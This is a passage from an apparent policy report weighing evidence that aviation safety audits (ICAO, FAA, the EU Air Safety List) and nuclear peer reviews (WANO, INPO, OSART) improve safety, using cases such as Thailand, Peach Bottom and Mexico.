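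The six-year delay before audits covered air navigation and aerodromes allows another test. If audits work, accidents linked to poor maintenance should have begun to fall earlier than accidents linked to runways or air traffic control. If both kinds fell together, the audits would be a less likely explanation. For this comparison, people who did not know when each state was audited would need to code the accident causes carefully.

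ICAO could produce much stronger evidence by randomizing the order of its audits. It could group the states due for an audit within the next three years by score and traffic, then choose at random which in each group go first. States with urgent problems could be left out of the draw. Every state would still be audited, and those audited later would serve as a comparison group until their turn.

Accidents would still be too rare to be the outcome measured in such a trial, since ICAO carries out only about 12 full audits a year. The researchers would need a more common outcome, such as serious defects that foreign inspectors find on a state's aircraft abroad. If inspectors found such defects in 10 per cent of checks, detecting a fall to 8 per cent would take about 3,200 checks in each group, and somewhat more because aircraft from the same country tend to have similar problems. These findings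 would be a better test than another ICAO score because the inspectors work for other governments and have no stake in ICAO's results.

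## Whether reviewed nuclear plants run more safely

American nuclear plants have far fewer unexpected shutdowns than they did in 1980, and reviews by fellow operators are probably part of the reason. The evidence that international reviews help is much weaker. WANO reports that its members' performance has improved, but it has reviewed every commercial plant, so there are no unreviewed plants to compare them with. It also keeps the results secret, so outsiders cannot match its findings to what happened afterwards.

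Severe accidents are too rare to show whether reviewed plants run more safely. The nuclear power industry has had three since 1979, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one every 16 years. By the same calculation as for air accidents, detecting even a halving of the rate would take more than 700 years of data before the change and more than 700 after it.

### Measures that stand in for accidents

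Regulators and operators count more common problems instead. Each has a plausible link to accidents, but each can also mislead.

| Measure | Why it may point to danger | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns | Something has gone wrong, and the crew and equipment must cope with a sudden change | A plant that keeps running when it should stop for an inspection has fewer |
| Safety-system failures | Equipment that the plant would need in an accident does not work | Plants that test badly find fewer failures |
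| Worker radiation dose | Poorly planned maintenance exposes staff for longer | Postponing maintenance also lowers the dose |
| Reportable events | Small faults and mistakes can combine into an accident | More reports may mean more openness, not more danger |

The NRC, the American regulator, publishes each plant's rate of unplanned shutdowns, or "scrams", per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, which is roughly a year's running time.

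Scrams are now so rare that counting them over the four years between WANO reviews is too short a test of whether a particular plant has become safer. StoneTurn (2011), a consultancy, put the average in the American nuclear industry at 0.36 per reactor per year. By the Poisson formula, a reactor that stays at that rate has a 24 per cent chance of going four years without a scram, while one that has halved its underlying rate still has a 51 per cent chance of at least one.

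The NRC's overall ratings do not separate plants much either. For 2025 it put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). All 90 may deserve it, but StoneTurn points out that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was also in the top category just before a near-disaster in 2002, when workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The industry's own reviewers were regularly visiting every American plant by then, so a top rating and regular reviews together did not guarantee that the plant was safe.

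### A trend that nearly every plant shares

Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, told Nuclear Engineering International in 2016 that performance on the key indicators had improved steadily since WANO's founding in 1989 and had mostly reached WANO's goals. He gave no figures. He also said that members were reporting more events, which he considered a gain in transparency. He may be right, but then researchers cannot treat a fall in reported events as progress.

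An undated trade article by World Construction Network reports that all of WANO's indicators improved for several years, after which output, automatic shutdowns, radiation exposure and waste showed signs of levelling off. A plant that already goes most years without an automatic shutdown has little room to improve on that measure. These indicators have therefore become less useful for detecting any effect reviews still have.

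Plant safety has probably improved, but the trend cannot show what caused the improvement. Over the same decades, plants replaced old equipment, regulators changed their rules and crews gained experience. If nearly all plants improve together, the trend looks the same whether the reviews caused most of the improvement or none of it.

WANO could learn more by comparing plants it first reviewed early with those it first reviewed late. Its first review was in 1992, and it had reviewed every commercial plant by February 2010. If reviews make plants safer, plants first reviewed in the 1990s should have improved sooner than the rest. WANO has the dates, findings and indicators to check this, although it would have to allow for the possibility that the keenest operators volunteered first. Outsiders would find the check difficult. Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026) observe in *Challenges and Strategies for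 the Standardization of WANO Best Practices* that limited disclosure of the results makes it hard to link WANO's work to outcomes.

The IAEA's OSART missions would be easier to study, because the agency publishes both its mission dates and performance data for individual reactors. Detecting a 25 per cent fall in scrams would take about 220 scrams before the missions and 165 after. At the American rate, that would require about 600 reactor-years of operation in each period, or five years at 120 reactors. OSART teams had visited 116 plants by the end of 2018, many with several reactors, so there should be enough data to detect a fall of that size. The researcher would also need a comparison group of similar plants that had no mission in those years. An effect of only a few per cent would still be too small to detect.

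### How American operators grade one another

The United States has the longest record of nuclear operators reviewing one another. Its nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence.

In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO then inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A team had about 20 people: a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The process took five or six weeks, two of them on site. INPO matched industry salaries, so it did not have the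 shortage of expertise that the commission saw among government inspectors.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, between 40 and 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. A 5 means operational problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives of all the member companies in a private room and shows them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 must explain it on the spot. One chief executive said that when the grades appear on the screen, "it kind of hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the method "management by embarrassment". At a dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO then congratulates only the plants with a 1.

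The grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. American nuclear operators insure their plants against damage and lost output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a company they own jointly. NEIL's staff can see the grades at INPO's office, and NEIL charges highly rated sites less. It also requires operators to belong to INPO or show that they have arranged equivalent oversight. According to the commission, no company had ever tried to leave INPO.

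NEIL loses money when plants break down, so its use of the grades is some evidence that they predict trouble. That evidence is limited because the companies that own NEIL also run INPO and may want the discounts mainly to reward good behaviour.

### Peach Bottom and Rees's account

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the "surprising success" of self-regulation in the American nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. Its title comes from a speech in which Walter McCarthy of Detroit Edison told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". WANO's founders later drew the same lesson from Chernobyl.

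Rees's best-known case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job, and they found serious problems again in a follow-up a year later. INPO scheduled more inspections, and its president wrote to the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and met the company's chief executive. The company still did not do enough. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry figures that INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, report that the new managers carried out INPO's reforms and the plant became safer and more reliable.

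The case shows the value of having a regulator behind the reviewers at least as much as it shows INPO's power, which is what many in the industry took it to prove. INPO found the problems early and described them accurately, but more than two years of letters, meetings and repeat inspections did not change the company's management. The panel's criticism had much more force once the plant was shut and the owner needed the NRC's permission to restart it.

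INPO used to send its review reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and concluded that INPO's staff were holding back to avoid upsetting chief executives. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, who ran INPO when it gave evidence to the oil spill commission, said this made discussions more candid. This evidence supports WANO's case for secrecy better than a general appeal to trust does, but it concerns what reviewers were willing to write and doesn't show whether workers told them more.

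Rees's book is better at explaining how INPO's influence worked than at measuring how much it improved safety. StoneTurn notes that INPO did not cooperate with Rees, who got its documents through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned operator subject to freedom of information law. INPO's grades remain secret, so a researcher would need its permission to find out whether plants graded 3 or 4 later had more shutdowns than plants graded 1, or improved faster after the annual meeting.

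### Why American plants improved

The improvement is large. According to slides by Ellis from about 2014, output rose from 63 to 92 per cent of capacity, automatic shutdowns at a typical plant fell from seven a year to none, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its former level. The NRC recorded about 25 safety-system activations across some 104 reactors in fiscal year 2007, which it describes as a dramatic fall since 1985.

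Taylor and Wolak credit INPO with a major part in the improvement but also give other explanations. The NRC changed its own oversight after Three Mile Island, and a utility-funded research institute helped standardise safety guidelines. Some states let owners earn more if their plants ran for more of the year. Companies merged, and better operators took over plants from weaker ones. Later, many owners began selling power in wholesale markets, where they earned nothing while a reactor was idle.

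The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, reported that automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90 per cent between 1980 and 1995, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). Most of the mergers and the move to wholesale markets came after that, so they cannot explain most of the fall in shutdowns, though they may explain later gains in output. INPO, the NRC's reforms, better equipment and growing experience remain likely causes.

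A statistical study from 1996 by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which Taylor and Wolak summarise, comes closer to a test. The researchers looked at how long American reactors ran before an unplanned outage and estimated the "hazard", meaning the chance of an outage at a given moment for a reactor that has been running without one until then. Their method, a proportional hazards model, has this general form:

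hazard at time t = baseline hazard at time t × e^(b × x)

Here x could be 0 before Three Mile Island and 1 after it. If b were −0.5, the hazard at every point in a run would be about 39 per cent lower after the accident. A real model includes other characteristics of each reactor in the same way.

The study found that the hazard fell significantly after the accident. It had already been declining as plants gained experience, but it then declined faster. The reduction was largest at the plants that had been most at risk.

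One would expect this if INPO worked, since its grades put the most pressure on the worst performers, but also if the NRC became tougher, since it had every reason to concentrate on the same plants. Some of the worst plants would have improved anyway through regression to the mean. INPO began work within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, at about the same time as the NRC's reforms, so comparing the periods before and after the accident cannot separate their effects.

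Dalton (2020), in *Nuclear Industry Performance At Highest Levels Ever, Says NEI*, reports that the industry's trade body credited INPO alongside the operators' own safety culture, a strong independent regulator and the NRC's focus on the most important risks. Ellis's slides describe self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient". INPO probably contributed to a real improvement, together with a regulator that could close plants, but nobody appears to have measured its share.

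### Why WANO has a harder task

WANO copied much of its review method from INPO, but it cannot reproduce the conditions in which INPO works. INPO's members all operate in one country under one regulator, the NRC. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants, so a company that ignores INPO's reviewers risks losing permission to run its reactor. WANO keeps its reviews confidential, so it cannot give regulators such warnings, and its members' regulators vary greatly in strength.

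American owners also share the cost of one another's failures. They jointly own NEIL, which insures their plants against damage, and federal law requires all reactor owners to contribute if the harm to the public from one company's accident exceeds its own insurance. No comparable arrangement covers all of WANO's members, so an operator may lose public support after an accident in another country but usually does not have to help pay for it.

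Size and culture matter too. In 2011, INPO could fit the chief executives of all 26 companies that ran American reactors into one room. When WANO began, 144 companies signed its charter. Prozesky told Nuclear Engineering International that the many languages and cultures made WANO very complex to run, and that WANO had not always appreciated this.

WANO has moved closer to INPO's American model. After Fukushima, it began giving each member's chief executive a number ranking the company's performance after a review. This should make a poor result harder to ignore. But if INPO's influence depends on insurers and the NRC as well as on embarrassment, WANO's number alone will achieve less than INPO's grades do.

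### What participants think of reviews

In a 2010 survey, the GAO asked members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety how well the review of national reports encouraged countries to write good ones. It received 32 answers.

| What peer review encourages in national reports | Very effective | Somewhat effective | Neither | Somewhat ineffective | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full overview of the nuclear programme | 17 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
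| Description and acknowledgement of problems | 13 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Details of measures to strengthen safety | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Evidence of learning since the last report | 10 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Greater accuracy | 8 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Enough technical detail to understand safety concerns | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Thirty of the 32 respondents thought that peer review was very or somewhat effective at getting countries to acknowledge problems. This is weak evidence that peer review makes plants safer, because a country can acknowledge a problem in a report without fixing it. The respondents also represented countries that write the reports and review each other's, so they were judging a process they had put a lot of work into. They could not know what the reports would have contained without peer review.

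The differences between the answers are more useful than the overall approval, because politeness should affect every answer. Respondents were least convinced about technical detail, on which a third gave a neutral answer. Reviewers who lack that detail will find it hard to judge whether a country has dealt with a safety problem or only described it.

Researchers in LearnSafe, a project that the European Commission funded, took a more critical look at WANO. Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003), in *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*, drew on WANO's documents and on meetings with its staff in Paris in 2002 and 2003. They reported that the same observations keep recurring in reviews. They suggested three possible reasons:

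- Findings may be too abstract for staff to connect with their daily work.
- A finding may reflect a deeper conflict within the organisation that has no satisfactory solution.
- The plant may have so many urgent tasks that it never reaches the subtler ones.

WANO's staff confirmed the problem but were unsure how best to solve it. They had no incentive to exaggerate it, so their admission is stronger evidence than their praise would be. The admission also fits the OSART record, in which plants had fully resolved only about half their findings by the follow-up visit. However, the paper does not count how many findings recurred, and WANO has since made its reviews more frequent.

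Wahlström and colleagues identified other weaknesses. A plant might accept a review only because of mounting pressure, and the visit could then become "an empty exercise". Reviewers had no agreed model of what makes a plant safe, and relied heavily on their own experience to decide what counted as a problem. In time, plants might learn the usual questions so well that reviewers would find little to report, so a fall in findings would not necessarily mean that plants had become safer.

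The researchers still concluded that reviews served their main purpose "very well", but they had no performance data to support this. Their detailed account of what goes wrong is therefore more valuable than that conclusion.

### The Ohi plant

WANO presents Kansai Electric's Ohi plant in Japan as an example of what a review can do. After Fukushima, the plant's managers put great effort into modifications and new procedures to meet stricter regulations. This unintentionally made the plant worse at managing safety during shutdowns, and staff performance also declined. WANO reviewers identified both weaknesses in 2015.

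The plant's general manager then told staff that nuclear safety took priority over everything else. Managers received clearer roles and deadlines, and senior staff checked whether managers met them. Reviewers from INPO and WANO trained line managers to watch work in the field and spot problems. The plant also began regularly assessing these observations, its fire protection and its efforts to keep loose objects out of equipment. WANO later noted significant improvements in the areas its reviewers had criticised. One reactor returned to commercial operation in April 2018, and a second was running at full power by May.

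The case is useful because it describes managers going out to watch people work, which is a change in safety practice and not just in documents. The review also seems to have found something the plant's managers had missed while they were busy satisfying their regulator, which makes it more likely that the visit mattered.

But WANO chose the example, judged the result and published no figures. The usual indicators, such as unplanned shutdowns, would not have helped much with a reactor that was already shut down. WANO could have counted maintenance mistakes before and after the changes, or asked different reviewers to repeat the observations from the first visit.

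## How publicity, loss of market access and outside help make findings stick

Aviation authorities have corrected serious findings fastest when their airlines stood to regain international routes and foreign experts helped with the work. Publicity adds pressure, but some states have left publicly known problems unresolved for years. Most of the evidence comes from individual countries, and the three influences are hard to separate because they often occur together.

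### Thailand's recovery

In January 2015, ICAO auditors made 572 findings in Thailand, including 33 significant safety concerns, mainly about how the government certified airlines. On 18 June ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its public website, and in December the FAA lowered the country to Category 2. According to The Nation Thailand's *FAA upgrades Thailand to CAT1, Clears Thai Airlines for US flights* (2025), the main problems included gaps in the regulator's legal powers and too few inspectors qualified on the aircraft Thai airlines flew.

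A single Thai government department used to regulate aviation, run airports and investigate accidents. From 1 October 2015 the government gave regulation to the new Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), airports to a separate department and accident investigation to the transport ministry, according to CAAT's *ICAO Effective Implementation Score of Thailand increased to 65.07% after ICVM* (2019). Inspectors who found fault with a state airport no longer had to criticise colleagues in their own department.

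CAAT rewrote regulations, hired and trained technical staff, and required every airline that flew internationally to qualify for a new certificate. CAA International, the advisory arm of the British aviation regulator, began helping in April 2016. British experts in Thailand worked on recertifying 20 airlines and helped CAAT prepare for ICAO's return, according to AviationPros' *ICAO Lifts Thailand Significant Safety Concern* (2017). CAAT's director general at the time, Chula Sukmanop, said they had "played a very big part in our success". Experts from France, Japan and the European Union also helped.

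In September 2017 an ICAO team checked the 33 concerns and some related findings, and on 6 October ICAO removed the red flag. Eleven airlines had their new certificates by then and others were still waiting, according to CAAT's *Thailand red flag lifted* (2017). Thailand had dealt with the immediate dangers, but it still had 463 findings, or 81 per cent of the original number.

The next table gives Thailand's effective implementation score at each stage.

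| Date | What ICAO did | Score from Thai authorities (%) | Score from Asian Aviation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Full audit | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| September 2017 | Checked the significant safety concerns | 41.46 | 41.11 |
| May 2019 | Checked seven of the eight audit areas | 65.07 | 65.83 |
| September 2021 | Checked accident investigation off-site | No figure | 66.08 |
| January 2022 | Changed the audit questions | 61.60 | 61.60 |
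| August to September 2025 | Full audit | 88.03 (final) | 87.71 (preliminary) |

The two series differ by less than a point, partly because some of the figures are preliminary. Asian Aviation also reports a preliminary 91.35 per cent for 2025, but this covers only the areas that CAAT runs itself, which exclude accident investigation. The final overall figure comes from a paper that Thailand (2026) presented to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation chiefs.

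The American rating took much longer to recover. The FAA began a reassessment in November 2024 and made 36 findings. CAAT had resolved them all by 12 March 2025, and the FAA restored Category 1 on 22 April, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). The Nation Thailand dates the 36 findings to the 2015 downgrade. CAAT's version is probably right, since CAAT took part in the reassessment and gives dates for each stage.

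### Which pressure moved which step

Thailand's government split up its aviation department within four months of the red flag and before the American downgrade to Category 2, so the downgrade cannot have caused that reform, although ministers may have feared it was coming. The recertification of airlines directly addressed the concerns behind the red flag, but most of that work took place while the downgrade was also in force.

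Thailand's score rose by only about 7 points while the flag was in place and by almost 24 in the 19 months after ICAO removed it. The score changed only when ICAO checked the work, and the 2017 team examined only the significant concerns and some related findings. Thailand may therefore have done much of the other work before October 2017 and received credit for it only in 2019. The larger rise after the flag's removal doesn't necessarily mean that publicity mattered little or that reform speeds up once the emergency is over.

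The American restriction lasted more than nine years, so it did not force quick compliance. But once the FAA gave CAAT a list of 36 findings to close to regain Category 1, CAAT closed them all within about four months. A specific list and a reward it could soon earn seem to have worked better than years of general disapproval. The last 36 findings may also have been easier to close than the first 572, because CAAT had had almost a decade to build up its staff and rules.

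Thailand's score rose by an unusual amount, about 54 points, between the full audits of 2015 and 2025. Only four of the 89 repeat audits that ICAO analysed for 2014 to 2024 showed a rise of 50 points or more, so other governments should not expect the same result from the same measures.

### From confidential reports to red flags

ICAO's voluntary assessments in the 1990s were confidential. When its Assembly debated compulsory audits in 1998, 53 African states presented a paper that treated audit findings as confidential. European and North American governments wanted ICAO to release enough for other states to judge a country's oversight. The Assembly chose more openness, and ICAO introduced it gradually:

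- By 2002, governments could read summaries of one another's audits on a secure website.
- In 2004, the Assembly told ICAO to give all member states the full reports.
- In March 2006, the world's aviation chiefs agreed to release results to the public by 23 March 2008. They did so over "strong reservations", according to AeroSafety World (2007).
- In January 2014, ICAO began publishing unresolved significant safety concerns on its public site, according to ICAO's *Safety Monitoring*.

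ICAO also decided to name any government that refused to publish. Just after the 2008 deadline it named six, including Iran, Kazakhstan and Zimbabwe, and by mid-July all the audited states had agreed. Naming them evidently worked, but a state could comply by releasing a one-page chart, which rated each element of oversight from 1 to 10, instead of its full report. AeroSafety World (2008) could establish what 75 states had chosen for the round of audits then under way, and 61 of them had released only the chart. Thailand was among them, as were Australia, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The full reports averaged 152 pages, so the chart left out most of the detail.

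Openness may also have helped ICAO get states to cooperate. In 2006, 26 states had not been through an audit, had not sent a corrective action plan or had not received a follow-up mission. By July 2008 the number was nine. During that time ICAO had a new procedure for reporting persistently uncooperative states to every other government, but it had also begun a new round of audits and given some of the 26 practical help. For two of the 26, it had only scheduled visits. The figures also measure participation, not whether inspections improved.

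A red flag can hurt a country even if few passengers ever see it, because other governments act on it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 368/2014* (2014) records that European officials asked member states to prioritize inspections of aircraft from countries with significant safety concerns. Airlines from those countries could therefore expect more checks and delays at European airports.

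Publicity does not always bring a quick solution, as Haiti's case shows. ICAO identified a significant safety concern about Haiti's certification of airlines in December 2012 and announced that Haiti had resolved it only in 2019, according to ICAO's *Resolution of a Significant Safety Concern (SSC)* (2019). ICAO had begun publishing such concerns in 2014. Haiti's government had far less money and fewer trained staff than Thailand's, and publicity did not provide more of either.

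ICAO keeps the results of its separate security audits confidential because, it says, details of weaknesses could help people plan attacks.

### What a country loses in Category 2

The American rating can directly reduce airlines' income. If a country falls to Category 2, its airlines cannot start flying to the United States. Those already flying there can continue only at their existing level, and the FAA monitors them more closely. American airlines must also stop code-sharing with them, the practice of selling seats on a foreign airline's flights under an American airline's flight numbers. A code-share with a large American partner can bring a smaller airline many of its passengers.

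The FAA tightened these rules in a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). It said it would freeze services at current levels as soon as it notified a country of a reassessment, before deciding on a rating. It would also stop accepting certain safety approvals from that country's authority. But if a country fails, the FAA now gives it a corrective action plan and holds a meeting to agree deadlines.

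A government can hardly avoid the assessment if its airlines want American business. Rosenkrans's *Delving into IOSA* (2011) reports that the FAA automatically assigns Category 2 to a country that has an air safety agreement with the United States but does not admit inspectors within 60 days of notice.

John Barbagallo, who managed the FAA's international programmes, claimed in 2010 that the ratings had "pulled more than 100 countries up into compliance" because the programme "has teeth". The FAA's own figures do not support that number. It had assessed 102 countries by December 2010, and 22 of them were in Category 2, which leaves 80. Many of those 80 had probably met the standards from the start. The first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities assessed. If that share applied to all 102, about 68 began with deficiencies and the number that improved would be:

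68 − 22 = 46

This estimate is rough, since countries can rise and fall more than once. Forty-six would still be impressive, but it would include countries that improved for other reasons. There had also been 22 countries in Category 2 in April 2006, so the total had not fallen in more than four years.

In 2022 the FAA offered a different figure as "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness": 90 per cent of rated countries were now in Category 1. But since 2013 it has removed countries from the list if their airlines have no American business and their authorities have little contact with the FAA. Suppose it rates 100 countries and 30 are in Category 2. If it removes 20 of those 30 for inactivity, the share in Category 1 rises from 70 per cent to:

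70 ÷ 80 × 100 = 87.5 per cent

No country's oversight has improved in this invented example. The FAA also removes inactive Category 1 countries, so the real effect could be smaller. But the 90 per cent figure is weak evidence without a count of the countries the FAA removed.

### The European Union's list

The European Union can ban an airline from its market entirely. It created its Air Safety List, first published in March 2006, after crashes in the early 2000s killed European passengers on airlines from Egypt, Tunisia, Colombia, Peru and Indonesia. Pierobon (2016) reports that the Commission saw inadequate oversight by airlines and authorities as a common factor.

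An airline on the EU Air Safety List cannot fly to, from or over the Union, unless it is only partially restricted. According to the European Commission, if a country's aviation authority cannot do its job, the Union can list all of that country's airlines to warn travellers, including airlines that have never flown to Europe. In December 2024 the list banned 129 airlines, 100 of them because of weak national oversight in 15 countries, according to the European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024). The total had reached 154 by June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU Air Safety List update* (2026).

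A Commission report called the list "an efficient dissuasive measure" after its first three years, according to AeroSafety World (2010). The number of countries on the list is poor evidence for or against that claim. In November 2009 the Union was banning all the airlines of 15 countries, and 15 years later it listed the same number of countries for weak oversight. But some countries have left the list and others have joined in that time, and any country that heeded the threat of a ban would never have appeared on it.

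The list puts pressure on airlines mainly through the legal ban, since few passengers check it. Europe Sun's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety* reports a survey for the Union in which half of Europeans knew the list existed and only 12 per cent checked it before flying. Only 8 per cent said they would still book a listed airline, so publicity could matter more if travel agents and booking sites passed on the warning.

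Indonesia was under American and European pressure at the same time, but for years neither seemed to raise its ICAO audit score. An audit in February 2007, the year of the American downgrade and the European ban, put the score at about 55 per cent, and Indonesia published the full 272-page report. The score was no higher in the mid-2010s, although changes to ICAO's questions make the figures hard to compare. It rose sharply only in 2017, and the Union cleared the last Indonesian airlines in 2018. Airport Technology calls this a testament to the improvements that the list encourages. That may be partly true, but many other things could have contributed in the decade after the ban.

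To measure the effect of a downgrade or a ban, a researcher would need to compare countries that lost market access with countries that had similar ICAO scores but kept it. The comparison should start several years before the penalty, to allow for regression to the mean, and use an outcome that the FAA and the Commission do not judge, such as accidents or ICAO's scores for inspection. The totals that the two agencies cite meet none of these requirements.

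### Airlines that demand audits from one another

Airlines can also withhold business. United Airlines requires code-share partners that fly in its colours to pass IATA's audit, IOSA. British Airways may rely on a partner's place on the IOSA registry instead of auditing the partner itself. An airline that wants these contracts therefore has to act on IOSA's findings, even if its government is indifferent.

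Each audited airline controls who sees its report, which weakens the scheme. Colgan Air was on the IOSA registry when one of its aircraft crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. IOSA and US Defense Department auditors had found the company's system for checking itself ineffective. Colgan had completed a plan to close the IOSA findings in September 2007. The FAA inspector responsible for the airline knew about the audits but had no copies of the reports and thought the IOSA findings were minor. Commercial pressure had led the company to close its findings without making sure the regulator understood them.

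### Mexico and the value of outside help

The FAA lowered Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States, and American airlines had to stop selling Mexican flights under their own codes. The FAA then signed technical assistance agreements with Mexico's aviation authority and sent expert teams several times over two years. It restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

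Mexico regained its rating in 28 months, while Thailand took more than nine years. American help may be one reason, since FAA experts know what an FAA assessor will look for. Mexico's airlines also depend heavily on the American market, so its government had more to lose from each month of delay. Mexico may also have had fewer or easier problems to fix. The FAA's announcement does not give the number of findings or describe what changed in Mexican inspections.

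The FAA also judged the results of its own assistance. Its staff had reason to want the project to succeed, as did American airlines waiting to resume their code-shares. An ICAO check of the same work would have been better evidence, though ICAO also helps countries it audits.

Help matters most where a government accepts the findings but cannot act on them. In 2004, ICAO reported that 36 audited states had not made appropriate progress with their corrective action plans. Its Assembly had already recognised that some states lacked the money, technical means or staff to act on the findings. ICAO later set up a board of senior managers to coordinate help for states with serious problems or neglected plans. By the end of 2014, the board had considered the cases of 17 states, six of them over security. ICAO's regional offices also wrote a plan for each state with significant safety concerns.

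Foreign experts cannot replace a permanent inspectorate. If they, rather than local staff, write the manuals and recheck the airlines, the work may stop when their contract ends. Thailand used its advisers more sensibly, hiring and training its own staff at the same time.

### Weighing the three levers

How long each penalty lasted gives a crude comparison. The dates for Nepal come from AirlineRatings' *What airlines are on the EU blacklist and what is means*.

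| Country | Penalty | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | US Category 2 | May 2021 to September 2023 |
| Thailand | ICAO red flag | June 2015 to October 2017 |
| Thailand | US Category 2 | December 2015 to April 2025 |
| Haiti | ICAO significant safety concern, under a policy of publication from 2014 | December 2012 to 2019 |
| Indonesia | EU ban | 2007 to 2018 for the last airlines |
| Nepal | EU ban | Since 2013 |
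| Kyrgyzstan | EU ban | About 20 years, until June 2026 |

The two countries that recovered quickly had large airline industries and a good deal of foreign help. Nepal and Kyrgyzstan had less traffic to lose and smaller governments to make the changes. Nepal's mountains also make flying there unusually dangerous, but the European Union bans Nepali airlines because of how the country's authorities oversee them.

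Loss of market access is probably the strongest motive, because it gives airlines, tourism businesses and finance ministers a reason to care about the aviation authority's staffing. Prime Minister Prayut Chan-o-cha and the Thai cabinet took part in the effort to lift the red flag, and the findings of a technical audit would not normally attract attention at that level. But Indonesia and Thailand also show that a government can tolerate lost access for years. Outside help determines whether a motivated government can finish correcting the deficiencies. Publicity is the cheapest of the three and the only one that can reach every country, but its effect seems to depend on someone else's response, such as a government ordering more inspections or an airline cancelling a contract.

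The US nuclear industry has a similar combination, in which operators' private grades matter more because insurers and the regulator back them. The IAEA can publish a critical report on a reactor, but it can't exclude the owner from a market.

### Do ratings reach the countries that need them?

The FAA assesses only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or share codes with American airlines. A country whose airlines fly only at home or to a few neighbours can ignore the rating, even though its passengers may be in the most danger. Even in a rated country, Category 1 and Category 2 do not apply to domestic flights or flights to third countries. Thailand's recertification covered the airlines that flew internationally, which were the ones foreign governments had an interest in.

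Supporters can reply that FAA ratings also matter in countries where the US law behind them doesn't apply. South Korea refers to the ratings in its own decisions, according to The Nation Thailand. *Thailand's Aviation Authority Achieves Major Milestones in 2025*, on the Thai government's site Thailand.go.th, reports that Category 1 allows Thai airlines to expand to South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong. Better laws and better-trained inspectors should also make domestic flights safer, since the same authority oversees domestic and international flights. This is a good reply for countries like Thailand, but it does little for a country with no sizeable international airline, where ICAO's publicity and assistance are the only remaining ways to encourage improvement.

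### Commercial and political motives

A downgrade stops a country's airlines from adding flights to the United States but leaves their American competitors free to expand on the same routes. The FAA alone decides the rating, and its published risk factors for choosing which countries to reassess include inquiries from Congress and the Transportation Department's "initiatives". Such pressures probably sometimes affect the choice. Latin American governments had a similar worry in 2006, when they asked ICAO to watch for improper use of its published audits.

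There are also good reasons to think safety is the main motive. The FAA measures countries against ICAO's standards, not American ones. It gives them its checklist in advance and lets them show what they have corrected before it settles on a rating. Israel, a close American ally, was in Category 2 at the end of 2010, as were Croatia and the Philippines. American airlines also lose money when they have to end their code-shares.

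States also have a legal basis for acting alone. The Chicago Convention obliges them to recognise another country's aircraft and crew certificates only if that country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. France's representative told ICAO's Council in 2004 that a state could not be prevented from acting against an unsafe airline, and that France had already done so. In the European survey, 75 per cent of respondents trusted the Union to update its list without political or economic influence. That trust helps the Union's reputation, but passengers cannot know how officials reached their decisions. Publishing the findings behind each rating would be a better safeguard, because other governments could then check whether similar countries were treated alike.

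### Preparing for the test

A government under pressure to regain a rating may learn to pass audits instead of overseeing airlines. Thailand's own account of its 2025 audit offers some evidence of this. The Thai regulator, CAAT, held mock interviews, set up a command centre and prepared a folder of evidence for each audit question, with the relevant passages highlighted. It advised other states to consider limiting industry visits to essential personnel.

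Thailand's (2026) paper for an airport working group describes the preparations in more detail. Singapore's aviation authority and a regional cooperation programme helped with a mock audit. CAAT appointed spokespeople trained in audit techniques and arranged a space behind a backdrop where staff could confer. It briefed airports on the questions they would face and advised that "aligned answers" from regulator and airport strengthen auditors' confidence. Such answers may be true, but they may also have been rehearsed. CAAT's score for aerodromes rose from 49.59 to 84.62 per cent.

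Preparing for an audit can be useful in itself. CAAT says it updated its certification and surveillance records and checked that its evidence matched what inspectors did. Nick Lacey, whose company carries out IOSA audits, said preparation was probably "the major benefit of the audit", because airlines fix problems before the auditors arrive. In Thailand, auditors reviewed documents and also visited Don Mueang airport's runways, fire station and control tower. CAAT warned other states that auditors could choose any airport listed in the country's official aviation guide.

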